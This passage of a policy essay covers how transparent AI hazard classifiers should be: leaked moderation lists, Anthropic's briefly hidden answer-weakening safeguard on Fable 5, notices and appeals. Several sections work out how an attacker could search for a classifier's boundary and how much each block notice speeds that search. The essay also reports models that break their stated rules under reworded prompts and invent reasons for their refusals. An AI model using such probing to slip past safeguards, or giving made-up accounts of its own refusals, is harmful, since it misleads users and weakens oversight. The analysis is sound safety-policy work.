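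In October 2021 the news site The Intercept published a snapshot of the list, with minor redactions, and internal guidance for moderators. The Intercept's *Revealed* reported more than 4,000 people and groups on the list. Many were obvious choices, such as Islamic State commanders, but the list also included over 200 musical acts, a dead 14-year-old child soldier from Kashmir and the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company. Nearly 1,000 entries cited a US government sanctions list as their source, and some included passport and phone numbers from it.

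Facebook said it kept the list secret because it feared that publication would endanger its staff, create legal risks and help banned groups get around the rules. The Intercept reported that the company provided no information about any specific threat to an employee. Brian Fishman, the policy director responsible for the list, called this "an adversarial space" and said the company was as transparent as it could be.

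The leak let outsiders make objections they could not have made before. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reported that the list classed the Oromo Liberation Army, an armed Ethiopian group, as a violent non-state actor. Some users said they could not even mention its name on Facebook. Yet the leaked guidance allowed people to mention such groups and even praise their non-violent actions. If the users were right, Facebook was enforcing a stricter rule than its written one, and without the leak they would have had trouble proving it.

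Lawyers could also check one of the company's justifications. After the leak, Facebook's departing counterterrorism director said the company had a legal duty to follow US law on designated terrorists. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* answered that the US had not designated hundreds of the people and groups on the list. It argued that even for the rest, US law does not require a platform to remove praise, because the crime of "material support" requires coordination with the terrorist group. That is one legal reading, but nobody outside the company could have compared the list with the government's designations while the names were secret. Facebook's claim of a legal duty also mattered for review, because the Board may not hear cases where restoring a post could expose the company to criminal liability.

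Meta still declined to publish the names. A month after the leak, Meta (2021) changed the recommendation's status from "assessing feasibility" to "no further action" and decided to publish no further detail about the designations. It had previously cited risks to its teams and the difficulty of staying ahead of adversaries, and a Meta witness later gave a Canadian parliamentary committee much the same reasons, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. In explaining its 2021 decision, Meta did not mention any attack on staff or any evasion that had followed the leak. This is some evidence that the danger was smaller than the company had feared, but not very strong evidence, since Meta might keep such incidents quiet and the leaked snapshot soon went out of date.

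In March 2024 the Board asked for much less, only the number of entries in each tier and how many Meta had added or removed in the past year. Meta declined this too in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, its response to the Board's opinion on an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". The company argued that people could misinterpret the figures without the context of the full list. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, pointed out that Meta itself was withholding that context. A terrorist group could not learn how to avoid detection from a count of entries per tier, and Meta did not claim that it could.

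Meta was more willing to explain its procedures. It promised a fuller account of how it adds and removes names, and it was finishing a process for auditing the list. It had already set out conditions for removal. A group must not be designated by the US government under certain terrorism or drug-trafficking programmes, must have given up violence and hate, and must not have become a symbol of either. A group could use those conditions to argue for its removal if it knew it was on the list.

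An AI developer has a better reason to keep its training instructions secret than Meta had for its list of banned groups. A list of the laboratory steps that most worry the developer's experts could help an attacker who never uses its model. A terrorist group's name is not dangerous knowledge, and the group usually learns of its ban when its pages disappear. But Meta went from withholding names to refusing to release simple totals, so an AI developer that cites security should have to explain how an attacker could use the specific information it withholds.

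### Should a sound safeguard survive publication?

Cryptographers have long argued against this kind of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Keeping the design secret mostly hides its weaknesses from people who might fix them. By the same reasoning, a good hazard classifier should block a dangerous request even when the attacker has read its rules.

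The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because a classifier has no key. Someone using a cipher can publish its whole design, keep one short key secret and replace the key if it leaks. A classifier trained on examples makes mistakes near its boundary, and describing that boundary helps an attacker look for them. An attacker who finds one may get an answer that can't be withdrawn.

Secrecy protects the boundary only to the extent that the boundary is hard to find by trial and error. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to openly dangerous, and the classifier blocks everything past a certain point. He can find that point in about 10 tries by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeating. If each try carries a 2% chance that the developer notices him and closes his account, he has about an 82% chance of finishing.

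Real requests vary in many ways at once, so the attacker might need 200 questions instead. His chance of finishing before the developer catches him then falls to about 2%. If the developer had published the exact boundary, he wouldn't have needed to search for it. Secrecy therefore protects a complicated rule much better than a simple one, but only if the developer watches for people who probe it. It also offers less protection when an attacker can easily open new accounts.

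Developers can also argue that they need time to fix their rules before publishing them. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's detailed rules at launch, it would have exposed errors that it was about to fix. This is a good reason for a delay, but not for permanent secrecy. A developer that delays for this reason could set a date to reconsider publishing.

In the meantime, the developer could show the full instructions to invited testers and pay them to break the classifier. If testers who know the rules still fail, publication is less risky. Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws in its safeguards against misuse, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an assessment from the period of the Claude 4 models, withheld a point because the programme's terms were not public. Anthropic also promised not to sue researchers who report security flaws in good faith, but that promise excluded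 tests of the model itself, so someone who probed the classifier without an invitation could not rely on it.

The case for publishing the category and a subject-level description of the boundary already seems strong, because an attacker could learn most of this from a handful of blocked requests. The full training instructions should probably stay unpublished until adversarial testers have probed them, and the most hazardous passages may have to stay unpublished permanently.

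### Is the published rule the one that is applied?

A published rule is useful to the pharmacologist only if the system follows it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested a related question by comparing four models' descriptions of their own rules with their behavior.

Mittal first asked each model five questions about its policy in each of 45 categories of harm. The questions covered its default response, when it would refuse, when it would help, and whether a fictional or professional framing would change its answer. Another model then sorted the replies. It labeled a rule "absolute" if the stated policy was to refuse every request, "conditional" if the policy had exceptions, and "adaptive" if it also depended on how the request was framed. It labeled replies too vague to test "opaque".

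Mittal then gave the models requests from three existing test sets, in new conversations that did not include their stated rules. The largest set contained 450 supposedly harmful requests and 9,000 altered versions, including translations, dialect and misspellings. The three sets and four models together produced 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable requests on which a model's behavior matched its own rule, averaged over the categories.

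| Model | Categories with a claim of absolute refusal | Consistency score | Refusals of original requests | Refusals of altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

Most of the failures involved a model that claimed to refuse everything in a category and then helped. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most consistent, but it gave no testable policy for 13 categories. It refused to describe its rules on hate speech when Mittal asked. The four models had the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

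These results probably exaggerate the danger. In the religious proselytising category, DeepSeek's stated policy was to always refuse, but it then wrote a post praising Hinduism. The mistake was surely in the stated policy rather than the post. Mittal had asked the models for a "safety policy" and warned them that their answers would be tested, which may have made their stated policies stricter than their actual behaviour.

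The method has other weaknesses. Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that sorted the rules, as external to the four under test, although it was one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, matched 156 of its 180 classifications, so the overlap may not have mattered much. The models also ran on Microsoft's Azure service, and Mittal counted blocks by Azure's separate content filter as refusals by the model, so the filter may explain some of o4-mini's consistency.

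All four models are now old, and Mittal did not compare any developer's published policy with its product. But the study gives a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's own account of its rules. If the pharmacologist asks the model why she was blocked, it may describe a policy that doesn't exist, and it may have no information about the classifier that blocked her.

Neumann and colleagues argue that giving a model a policy as a prompt cannot guarantee that it will follow the policy, so moderators have to test how it behaves. They also note that some community moderators prefer to hide their instructions because they worry about "easier circumvention". Anthropic instead trains its classifier on examples based on its rules, but a trained classifier can also depart from the written rules. An outside tester could check for this without the secret instructions by writing requests that fall clearly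 on either side of a published boundary and counting how often the classifier gets them wrong.

GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23% when only the wording or language of the requests changed, and nobody needed to know the model's rules to make those changes. If a dedicated biology classifier were as easy to fool, hiding its rules would achieve very little, but Mittal's results don't show whether it is.

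### Redaction under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, offers a way to publish only part of a safety document. The law, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a shorter report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. That wording covers the category of restricted use and perhaps a summary of its boundary, but it doesn't seem to require developers to publish training instructions, thresholds or test prompts.

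A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

A developer applying this format to its classifier rules might write that it had removed two pages of laboratory steps because the list would help an attacker choose among them. The pharmacologist would then know what the missing pages cover, and she could still challenge the visible rule on molecular design. Meta's worry that people would misinterpret its totals doesn't match any of the grounds in the Act.

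The trade secrets ground is more troublesome because it has nothing to do with danger. In the Stanford CRFM assessment, Anthropic often declined to disclose details of its training data to protect "competitive advantages". A developer could have both safety and commercial motives for hiding a classifier rule, so it matters that the stated justification distinguishes between them. The Act does not require anyone independent to approve a redaction before publication, and it gives a blocked user no right to see the removed text.

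The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. A company that published one boundary for its biology classifier and knowingly enforced another might therefore break the law, even though the Act does not require it to publish the boundary in such detail.

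## Should users be told that a hazard restriction was applied, and why?

Even if Anthropic published exactly what its classifier restricts, the pharmacologist would still need to know that the classifier had acted on her request, and why. Otherwise she can only guess whether a disappointing answer came from a restriction or from a hard question. Platforms have sent users this kind of notice for years. Much of the evidence about the effects comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators of thousands of discussion communities remove posts and sometimes explain why.

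### Removal explanations on Reddit

The best-known study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. It grouped the moderators' explanations by theme and found that many taught users community norms. It then used regression models to relate the explanations to users' later behaviour. According to the abstract, which the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters* reproduces, explanations reduced the odds that moderators would remove a user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

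The result for bots matters to AI developers because their notices have to be automatic. In Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect unpaid moderators to also write explanations. Developers can't use that concern to justify leaving out notices, because their software can attach one to every block with almost no extra work.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users whose posts had been removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to post again. The UF Warrington College of Business describes later research by Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor on about 10,000 Reddit users. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote better-received posts, and the improvement was larger when moderators had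 given a reason.

None of this proves that the explanations caused the improvement. Moderators choose who gets an explanation, and they may be more likely to give one to newcomers who made an honest mistake and would have improved anyway. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the debating community ChangeMyView, notes that before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because the circumstances of the offending comment might explain the later change. Someone who breaks a rule during a heated argument will probably calm down whether or not a moderator steps in.

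*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, found that detailed explanations were associated with less rule-breaking afterwards in routine cases but could backfire when the violation was serious. This result is fairly weak, since only 33 of the 480 wording effects tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The study identified events from moderators' messages, so it mostly compared one kind of explanation with another, not explanation with silence.

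Zhou and colleagues also point out that nobody knows whether users who carry on after an explanation have accepted the rule or learned to get around it. That difference is often unimportant on Reddit, but it matters a great deal for hazard restrictions, because an attacker who triggers fewer blocks after reading an explanation may have learned to disguise his requests. The pharmacologist could also trigger fewer blocks by giving up on venom peptides, which would be a loss, since she broke no rule. The Reddit studies are decent evidence that people find explained decisions fairer, but almost no evidence about whether it is safe to explain a block on biology.

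### Hidden demotion

A platform can also restrict a post without removing it by ranking it lower or leaving it out of search results. Users call this shadow banning when the platform doesn't tell them. The usual defence of this secrecy is that spammers who learn of a restriction will open new accounts instead of continuing to post where nobody sees them.

That defence works only if the platform has correctly identified a spammer. An ordinary user whose posts get fewer replies can't tell whether the platform has hidden them or people have lost interest. In 2018 Twitter denied shadow banning anyone, but it defined shadow banning as making posts invisible to everyone except their author, and it acknowledged ranking some posts lower. In December 2022, journalists with access to internal records reported that staff had limited the reach of particular accounts, including that of the Stanford health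 economist Jay Bhattacharya. The company and its critics had been using "shadow banning" to mean different things, and users received no notice that could have told them whether their own accounts were restricted.

The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons also applies to demotion. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that X (formerly Twitter) had broken the Act by limiting the visibility of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly explaining why. The Act exempts deceptive commercial spam from this duty, which allows secrecy toward spammers but not toward everyone whom an automated system might mistake for one.

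### The invisible safeguard on Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried something close to hidden demotion, applied to its model's answers instead of users' posts. It launched Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which described a restriction on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

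Anthropic's stated reason for the new restriction, which Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would stop the people most willing to ignore the ban. The restriction was separate from Anthropic's safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and those against distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), all of which were visible from the start.

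thezvi's commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces the methods from the original card. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training to the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives the same 0.03%. This differs from Anthropic's launch estimate that safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, which counts sessions instead of traffic and covers the safeguards in general. Even a share this small could matter a lot to the people affected. If all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, Anthropic would have weakened about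 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be about 3%.

The backlash began within hours. Goldman quotes Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had written that the safeguard was narrow and would not affect the vast majority of coding work, but Neyshabur could not check this because the safeguard was hidden.

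Anthropic backed down within 48 hours. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, then its latest Opus model. On 11 June it replaced the passage in its *System Card* (2026) and noted this in a changelog. The revised card lists four subjects that trigger the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. Requests about frontier AI development now produce the same notice in Claude's apps, and the same kind of refusal in the API, as requests about the other three.

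Some later reports got the episode wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* claimed that the documentation had not disclosed the restriction and that Fable 5 had secretly rerouted requests to a lesser model. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a sentence deep in a system card, and Fable 5 itself was to write the weaker answers. But Anthropic withheld notice from the individual user, and the system card is a poor substitute for that.

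The reversal also left the rule in place, and people could argue about the rule only because they knew it existed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told reporters, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. thezvi, however, thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that hiding it was the serious mistake.

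### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic's argument for secrecy was stronger than its critics acknowledged. In the statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users probing it. It said an invisible one can be narrower, with "very few false positives", and ready sooner.

An attacker who can't tell a restricted answer from a full one doesn't know how to adjust his next request, so the developer needs a smaller safety margin. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned Goldman after the reversal that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. So making restrictions visible probably led to a few extra blocks for some honest users.

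A developer that hides its restrictions loses its best source of information about mistakes. A user can't report a block she doesn't know about, so the claim of very few false positives would have rested almost entirely on Anthropic's internal tests. Outside monitoring could also miss hidden restrictions. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 topics every two weeks and records how often they refuse. It detected unannounced changes, such as a rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel in August 2025. But tracking refusals would not reveal a model that deliberately gives worse answers to some questions instead of refusing them.

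The critics' more serious objection is that hidden weakening corrupts research. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method, and the safeguard makes the code subtly less effective. The method performs badly, so she concludes that the idea is wrong. If she publishes that conclusion, others may drop the idea too. With a visible fallback, she would know to write the code herself or use another model. Researchers who know that some answers are secretly worse also have reason to doubt the good ones, which makes the 99.97% of traffic that Anthropic left alone less useful to anyone working near the restricted subject.

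Even in biology, where secrecy looks more tempting, hidden weakening seems indefensible for a system that makes anything like as many mistakes as the classifier in the earlier invented example. A visible block sends a would-be bioweapon maker to another model, while a plausible but faulty protocol could waste months of his time, but it could also waste months of the pharmacologist's. If that classifier triggered faulty answers instead of blocks, the developer would secretly mislead about 2,100 honest users for each attacker. Some of those users would be working with toxins or infectious material, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

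The case for keeping an investigation secret is stronger. Banks in many countries have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and the law generally forbids them to tell the customer about the report. An AI developer might likewise not disclose that it is watching an account for signs of an attack. This differs from passing off a deliberately worse answer as the model's best effort, because an innocent user loses nothing by not knowing that someone checked her account and found nothing wrong.

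### Rerouted requests on Codex

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its guidance for programmers using the coding tool Codex, explains that automated monitors look for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex and send high-risk requests to a fallback model, GPT-5.2, which has weaker hacking skills. The request logs show which model answered, and Codex's command-line version displays a message alerting the user. A user who thinks the monitors made a mistake can report it with a feedback command, or regain access to the stronger model by verifying her identity.

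When OpenAI wrote this guidance, only a test version of the command-line tool showed the message, and other versions were to follow within days. So OpenAI seems to have rerouted some users' requests before it showed them the notice. This was much less serious than the original plan for Fable 5, since GPT-5.2 still answered as well as it could and OpenAI intended to tell users. But a security engineer who didn't check the logs in those first days could have made the same kind of mistake as the researcher with the weakened code.

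Naming the model that answered also doesn't tell the user whether the monitors flagged her request or her whole account. OpenAI was running at least some of its checks on whole accounts, and planned to move to checking single requests in most cases. If only one request was flagged, she can reword it or leave out an irrelevant file, but if her account was flagged, rewording won't help and she should apply for verified access. An attacker would also like to know which it was, because he would abandon a flagged account and open another. But he will probably work it out anyway once a few plainly harmless security questions go to GPT-5.2, so telling everyone gives away little.

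### How much does a notice give away?

Information theory offers a rough way to compare notices. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a message could name any of *n* equally likely possibilities, it carries log₂ *n* bits. When the possibilities have unequal probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average is lower:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

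A visible block already reveals the outcome, which carries at most one bit of information. An attacker learns a full bit from each result when the classifier blocks half of his requests. At a block rate of 99%, which Fable 5 nearly reached for biology at launch, he learns about 0.08 bits per request on average, because he can usually predict the result.

Naming one of the four grounds in Anthropic's system card adds at most another two bits of information, since log₂ 4 = 2. In practice it adds far less, because someone who asks about a virus already expects the biology classifier to be the cause. If he gives biology a 97% chance and each of the other grounds 1%, he gains about 0.24 bits on average from the notice. After he has seen a few notices, he learns almost nothing from another, because the ground will be the same. An honest user can learn much more. If the pharmacologist's code for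 analysing peptides triggers the cybersecurity classifier, she can tell from the ground alone that the block had nothing to do with venom.

Disclosing which detail triggered a restriction reveals more than disclosing that one was applied. If a request contains 1,000 phrases and any of them could have caused the block, naming the right one reveals about 10 bits of information. Without that detail, an attacker could need about 10 more attempts to find the phrase, removing half of the remaining text each time.

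Those saved attempts matter because every attempt gives the developer a chance to catch him. The attacker in the previous section, who needed 200 questions with a 2% risk of detection on each, finished only about 2% of the time. Suppose the classifier blocks half of his questions and names the triggering phrase each time. He then learns up to 6 bits per question on average instead of 1, because half of the questions give him 10 extra bits. At best, he needs about 34 questions, and his chance of finishing rises to about 50%. Real notices would often repeat information, so they would help him less than this, but they would still improve his chances.

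Bits measure how much someone learns, not how dangerous the information is. A single bit could do great harm if it confirmed the missing step in a weapons protocol, while a user could learn 10 bits about which page of a tax form confused the classifier without endangering anyone. So a developer also has to consider what the information is about. Telling a user the ground for a block is less worrying because the developer has already published the list of grounds.

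### A graded notice

These differences suggest a notice with several levels of detail. The subjects in the table are illustrative, and the figures are upper limits.

| Level | What the pharmacologist would read | Most it adds | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A classifier flagged this request, and Opus 5 wrote the answer | 1 bit | Everyone, every time |
| Ground | Biology and chemistry | 2 bits, for four grounds | Everyone, every time |
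| Published subject | Molecular design | 3 bits, for eight subjects | Everyone, if the subject is on a public list |
| Location | An uploaded file, not the message | 2 bits, for four possible places | Everyone, a limited number of times |
| Triggering detail | The passage that caused the block | About 10 bits, for 1,000 phrases | Verified users in low-risk cases; otherwise only a reviewer |

Users should be told whether a classifier or the model itself declined the request, and whether the restriction applies to that request or to their account. A user can often resolve a refusal by the model by adding a sentence of context, but a classifier may keep blocking the same files whatever she writes.

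Knowing where the triggering content was would be especially useful to the pharmacologist, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads. If she learned that one of her papers triggered the restriction, she could remove it and ask again. But an attacker could put each paragraph in a separate file, so that the location would reveal which paragraph triggered the restriction. The developer should therefore describe the location only broadly and limit how many of these notices an account can receive in a month. The limit would be weak against someone who can open many accounts, but such an attacker can also search for the boundary without any notices.

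The Santa Clara Principles recommend a notice that identifies the exact content at issue. Most users would get less than that, but enough to dispute the decision. The pharmacologist could argue that her question isn't molecular design, or that it is but the developer should trust her with the answer. Anthropic already provides the outcome, and for programmers the ground as well, so the published subject is the most valuable thing it could add. If a subject is so narrow that even its name could draw attention to a dangerous idea, the developer should give only the ground and list this exception in its public rules.

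Governments may also be involved in a restriction. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a test of ten models on political criticism, recommends telling users when a law, company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal, and which jurisdiction was involved. For a biology block, a notice that a government had required the rule would help a user direct her complaint to the right place and would be unlikely to help an attacker.

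### Why the model can't explain its own refusal

The easiest way to provide an explanation would be to let the pharmacologist ask the model why it didn't answer. But Mittal's comparison of stated and actual rules already gives one reason not to rely on the reply, even though it would probably be fluent and specific.

If a classifier caused the block, the model usually has no information about the decision, and after a fallback the user is talking to a different model. Unless the developer passes on the classifier's decision, Opus 5 can only give a plausible guess based on the conversation and what it learned in training about AI safety rules. For example, it might wrongly answer that Anthropic forbids all questions about venom.

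A model's account of its own refusal is also unreliable, though for a different reason. The model generates the explanation as it does any other text, without looking up a record of what caused the refusal. The Oversight Board found models citing rules that, as far as it could tell, did not exist. Some declined to write a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman or Xi Jinping, saying they did not criticise named leaders, but then wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles III without mentioning any such rule. The explanation may be right in other cases, but a user who sees only one conversation cannot tell.

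Giving a user a confident but false reason can be worse than giving none. Dai and colleagues note that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation, so a made-up one may satisfy the pharmacologist and stop her from complaining. If she does complain, she will be contesting a rule that wasn't the reason for the refusal.

The notice should therefore come from the system that made the decision. Its record would show which classifier fired, under which version of the rules, and which model answered. Software could turn that record into a fixed message, and the developer could also give the record to the model so that it can answer follow-up questions based on what happened.

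Even this record doesn't fully explain a block, because a classifier typically produces a score without giving reasons. To find the detail responsible, the developer would have to remove passages from the request one at a time and rerun the classifier after each removal. If the block lifts only when the pharmacologist's second paper is removed, that is good evidence that the paper mattered, regardless of how a model explains the block. An attacker with enough accounts can run the same test, so the developer should run it on its own systems and save the result for whoever reviews the pharmacologist's complaint.

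## Can a blocked user appeal?

A reviewer can use a saved record of what triggered a block to check whether the classifier made a mistake, but not to settle a complaint about the rule itself. For example, if the pharmacologist's second paper triggered the block, the reviewer may see from the record that the classifier misclassified it.

### Three ways to contest a block

A blocked user could be making any of three challenges:

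- Misclassification: the rule doesn't cover the request, and the classifier caught it by mistake.
- Exemption: the rule covers the request, but the developer should lift it for this user.
- Rule: the restriction is too broad, and the developer should change it for everyone.

The three kinds of appeal need different evidence. A reviewer can decide a misclassification challenge by comparing the request with the rule, and the user's identity hardly matters. Someone who pastes in a résumé that mentions hacking skills isn't asking for help with hacking, whether or not they are a recruiter. For an exemption, the reviewer has to check the user's employer, purpose and account security, since anyone who stole the account would get the exemption too. A challenge to the rule itself requires evidence of how the restriction affects many users and how dangerous the subject is, which a single user rarely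 has.

Since Anthropic means to block molecular design, a careful reviewer looking for misclassifications would uphold the pharmacologist's block. She needs either an exemption or a change to the rule, and only the rule change would also help the next toxicologist.

### What appeals achieve on platforms

Platform appeals deal mostly with misclassification, and they can overturn a large share of the appealed decisions. In spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many human moderators at home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review and accepted that this would lead to more mistakes. The Financial Times reported that YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice the usual number. Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed half of them.

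People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 50% reversal rate doesn't mean that half of the removals were wrong. Appeals corrected only about 1.5% of all removals, so if even a tenth of the 11 million were mistakes, about 85% of the mistakes stayed in place. YouTube had chosen to over-remove, much as Anthropic chose to over-block biology on Fable 5, and appeals corrected only a small share of the resulting mistakes.

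Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified dispute bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. More than 3,300 were within its scope, and it issued about 1,500 decisions. It had 343 eligible disputes about YouTube but could decide only 29, because YouTube didn't send it the disputed content. An outside body reviewing hazard restrictions would also depend on the developer for the disputed material, and the developer would have a better excuse for withholding it.

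A legal duty to hear complaints doesn't guarantee that a platform handles them properly. KPMG compared the audits that the Digital Services Act requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties. Internal complaint handling was among the worst areas.

An appeal also doesn't necessarily make people feel better about a decision. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) reports an online experiment on appeals against automated moderation. The experiment compared several appeal designs with no appeal, and measured whether people saw the decision as fair, accountable and trustworthy and whether they felt in control. None of the designs improved any of these perceptions.

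This result is surprising, but it concerns perceptions, and an appeal that restores a wrongly removed post is useful even if the person who posted it still resents the platform. The participants' written comments may matter more for AI developers. They disputed the particular decision, but they also objected to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. Many people will therefore use a form meant for reporting misclassifications to challenge the rule itself. A reviewer who can only uphold or reverse one decision cannot act on those objections.

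### Who would appeal a hazard block?

In the earlier invented example, the classifier blocked 95 harmful requests and 199,998 harmless ones. Suppose each request came from a different user. Suppose also that only 1% of the users with harmless requests appeal, since most people will reword the question or give up, while half of those with harmful requests appeal because they badly want the answer. Finally, suppose a reviewer grants 90% of the appeals over harmless requests and 10% of those over harmful ones.

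| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 199,998 | 0.05% |
| Appealed | about 48 | about 2,000 | 2.3% |
| Released on appeal | about 5 | about 1,800 | 0.26% |

Releasing 1,800 harmless requests along with 5 harmful ones may be worthwhile, but it doubles the number of harmful requests that get an answer, because the classifier had missed only 5 before appeals. Even with appeals, more than 99% of the wrongly blocked requests stay blocked.

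The reviewer also does worse than releasing blocked requests at random. About 1 in 380 of the requests the reviewer releases is harmful, compared with about 1 in 2,100 under random release. To match random release, the reviewer would have to grant fewer than 2% of the harmful appeals. This comparison is a little unfair to the reviewer, because people who appeal probably need the answer more than those who don't.

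These results depend heavily on the guess that half of the harmful users would appeal. If they appealed at the same 1% rate as everyone else, only about one would, and the reviewer would probably turn him down. So the developer might gain more from an appeal process that deters attackers than from better reviewers. An attacker presumably doesn't want to show a passport, name an employer or have staff read his conversations. Some honest users won't want to either, but they risk less by doing so.

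Repeated appeals increase the risk that an attacker wins one. If the reviewer wrongly granted 10% of attackers' appeals and its mistakes were independent, an attacker who appealed ten times would have about a 65% chance of winning at least once. A reviewer should therefore see a user's earlier appeals, and the developer should limit how many each user can file.

### Reviewing the person

Developers have mostly responded by checking the person instead of the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". An attacker could send the same words, so reviewing the request again wouldn't help. Checking the person also saves work, because one decision can cover hundreds of later requests.

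Approving people instead of individual requests also makes each mistake more serious. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and a reviewer wrongly grants 10% of openly harmful requests. If the reviewer judges each request separately, the attacker has a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting all ten. If the reviewer approves people, the attacker needs to fool the reviewer only once.

But this comparison assumes that each of the ten requests looks harmful. An attacker who splits his project into innocent-looking questions might win 90% of his appeals, which gives him about a 35% chance of getting all ten answers. A reviewer who assesses the person can at least look at the whole history, provided the developer has kept it and continues to monitor the user after approval.

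Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early exemption from the company's weapons classifiers, for which staff manually checked an organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. The company listed abuse of such exemptions as a possible but unlikely way for an attacker to get help. It also paid outside firms to look for markets in leaked access keys from exempt organisations.

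### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's largest exemption scheme is for security professionals. It used to have a single level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing code that exploits a vulnerability | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
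| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work, basic account security | Stricter security, background checks, proof of a genuine testing team | The same security plus managed devices, authority to test critical systems, and a list of work the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
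| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

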